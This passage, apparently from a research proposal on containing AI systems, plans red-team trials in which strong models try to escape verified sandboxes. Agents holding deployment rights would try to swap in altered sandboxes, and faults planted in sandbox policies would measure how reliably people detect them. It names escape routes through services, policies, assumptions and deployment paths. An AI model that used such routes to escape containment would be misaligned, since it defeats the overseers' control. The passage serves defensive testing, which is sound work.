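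Teams of the strongest available models would then try to escape, with access to all the source code and proofs. For each escape, the researchers would record whether the fault lay in proved code, an assumption, a reachable service, the policy or the deployment path. If nearly all the escapes came through services and policies, companies would do better to remove connections and check policies than to prove more code. If they came mostly through unproved low-level code, it would be better to extend the proofs.

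The researchers would also give some of the attacking agents deployment rights. These agents would try each kind of replacement in the table above, and the researchers would measure whether an altered sandbox ever ran an agent and how long a check took to expose it. The trial should last several months and include ordinary configuration changes, since these can open new gaps.

To measure specification errors, one group would plant 60 faults in otherwise good policies, making some policies wrong, some incomplete and some empty. Other people would look for the faults by reading the policies, testing them against known incidents and restating them independently. If a method caught all 60, the researchers could be 95% confident that it misses at most about 5% of similar faults. Companies could run this part now, because it needs no new proofs or hardware.
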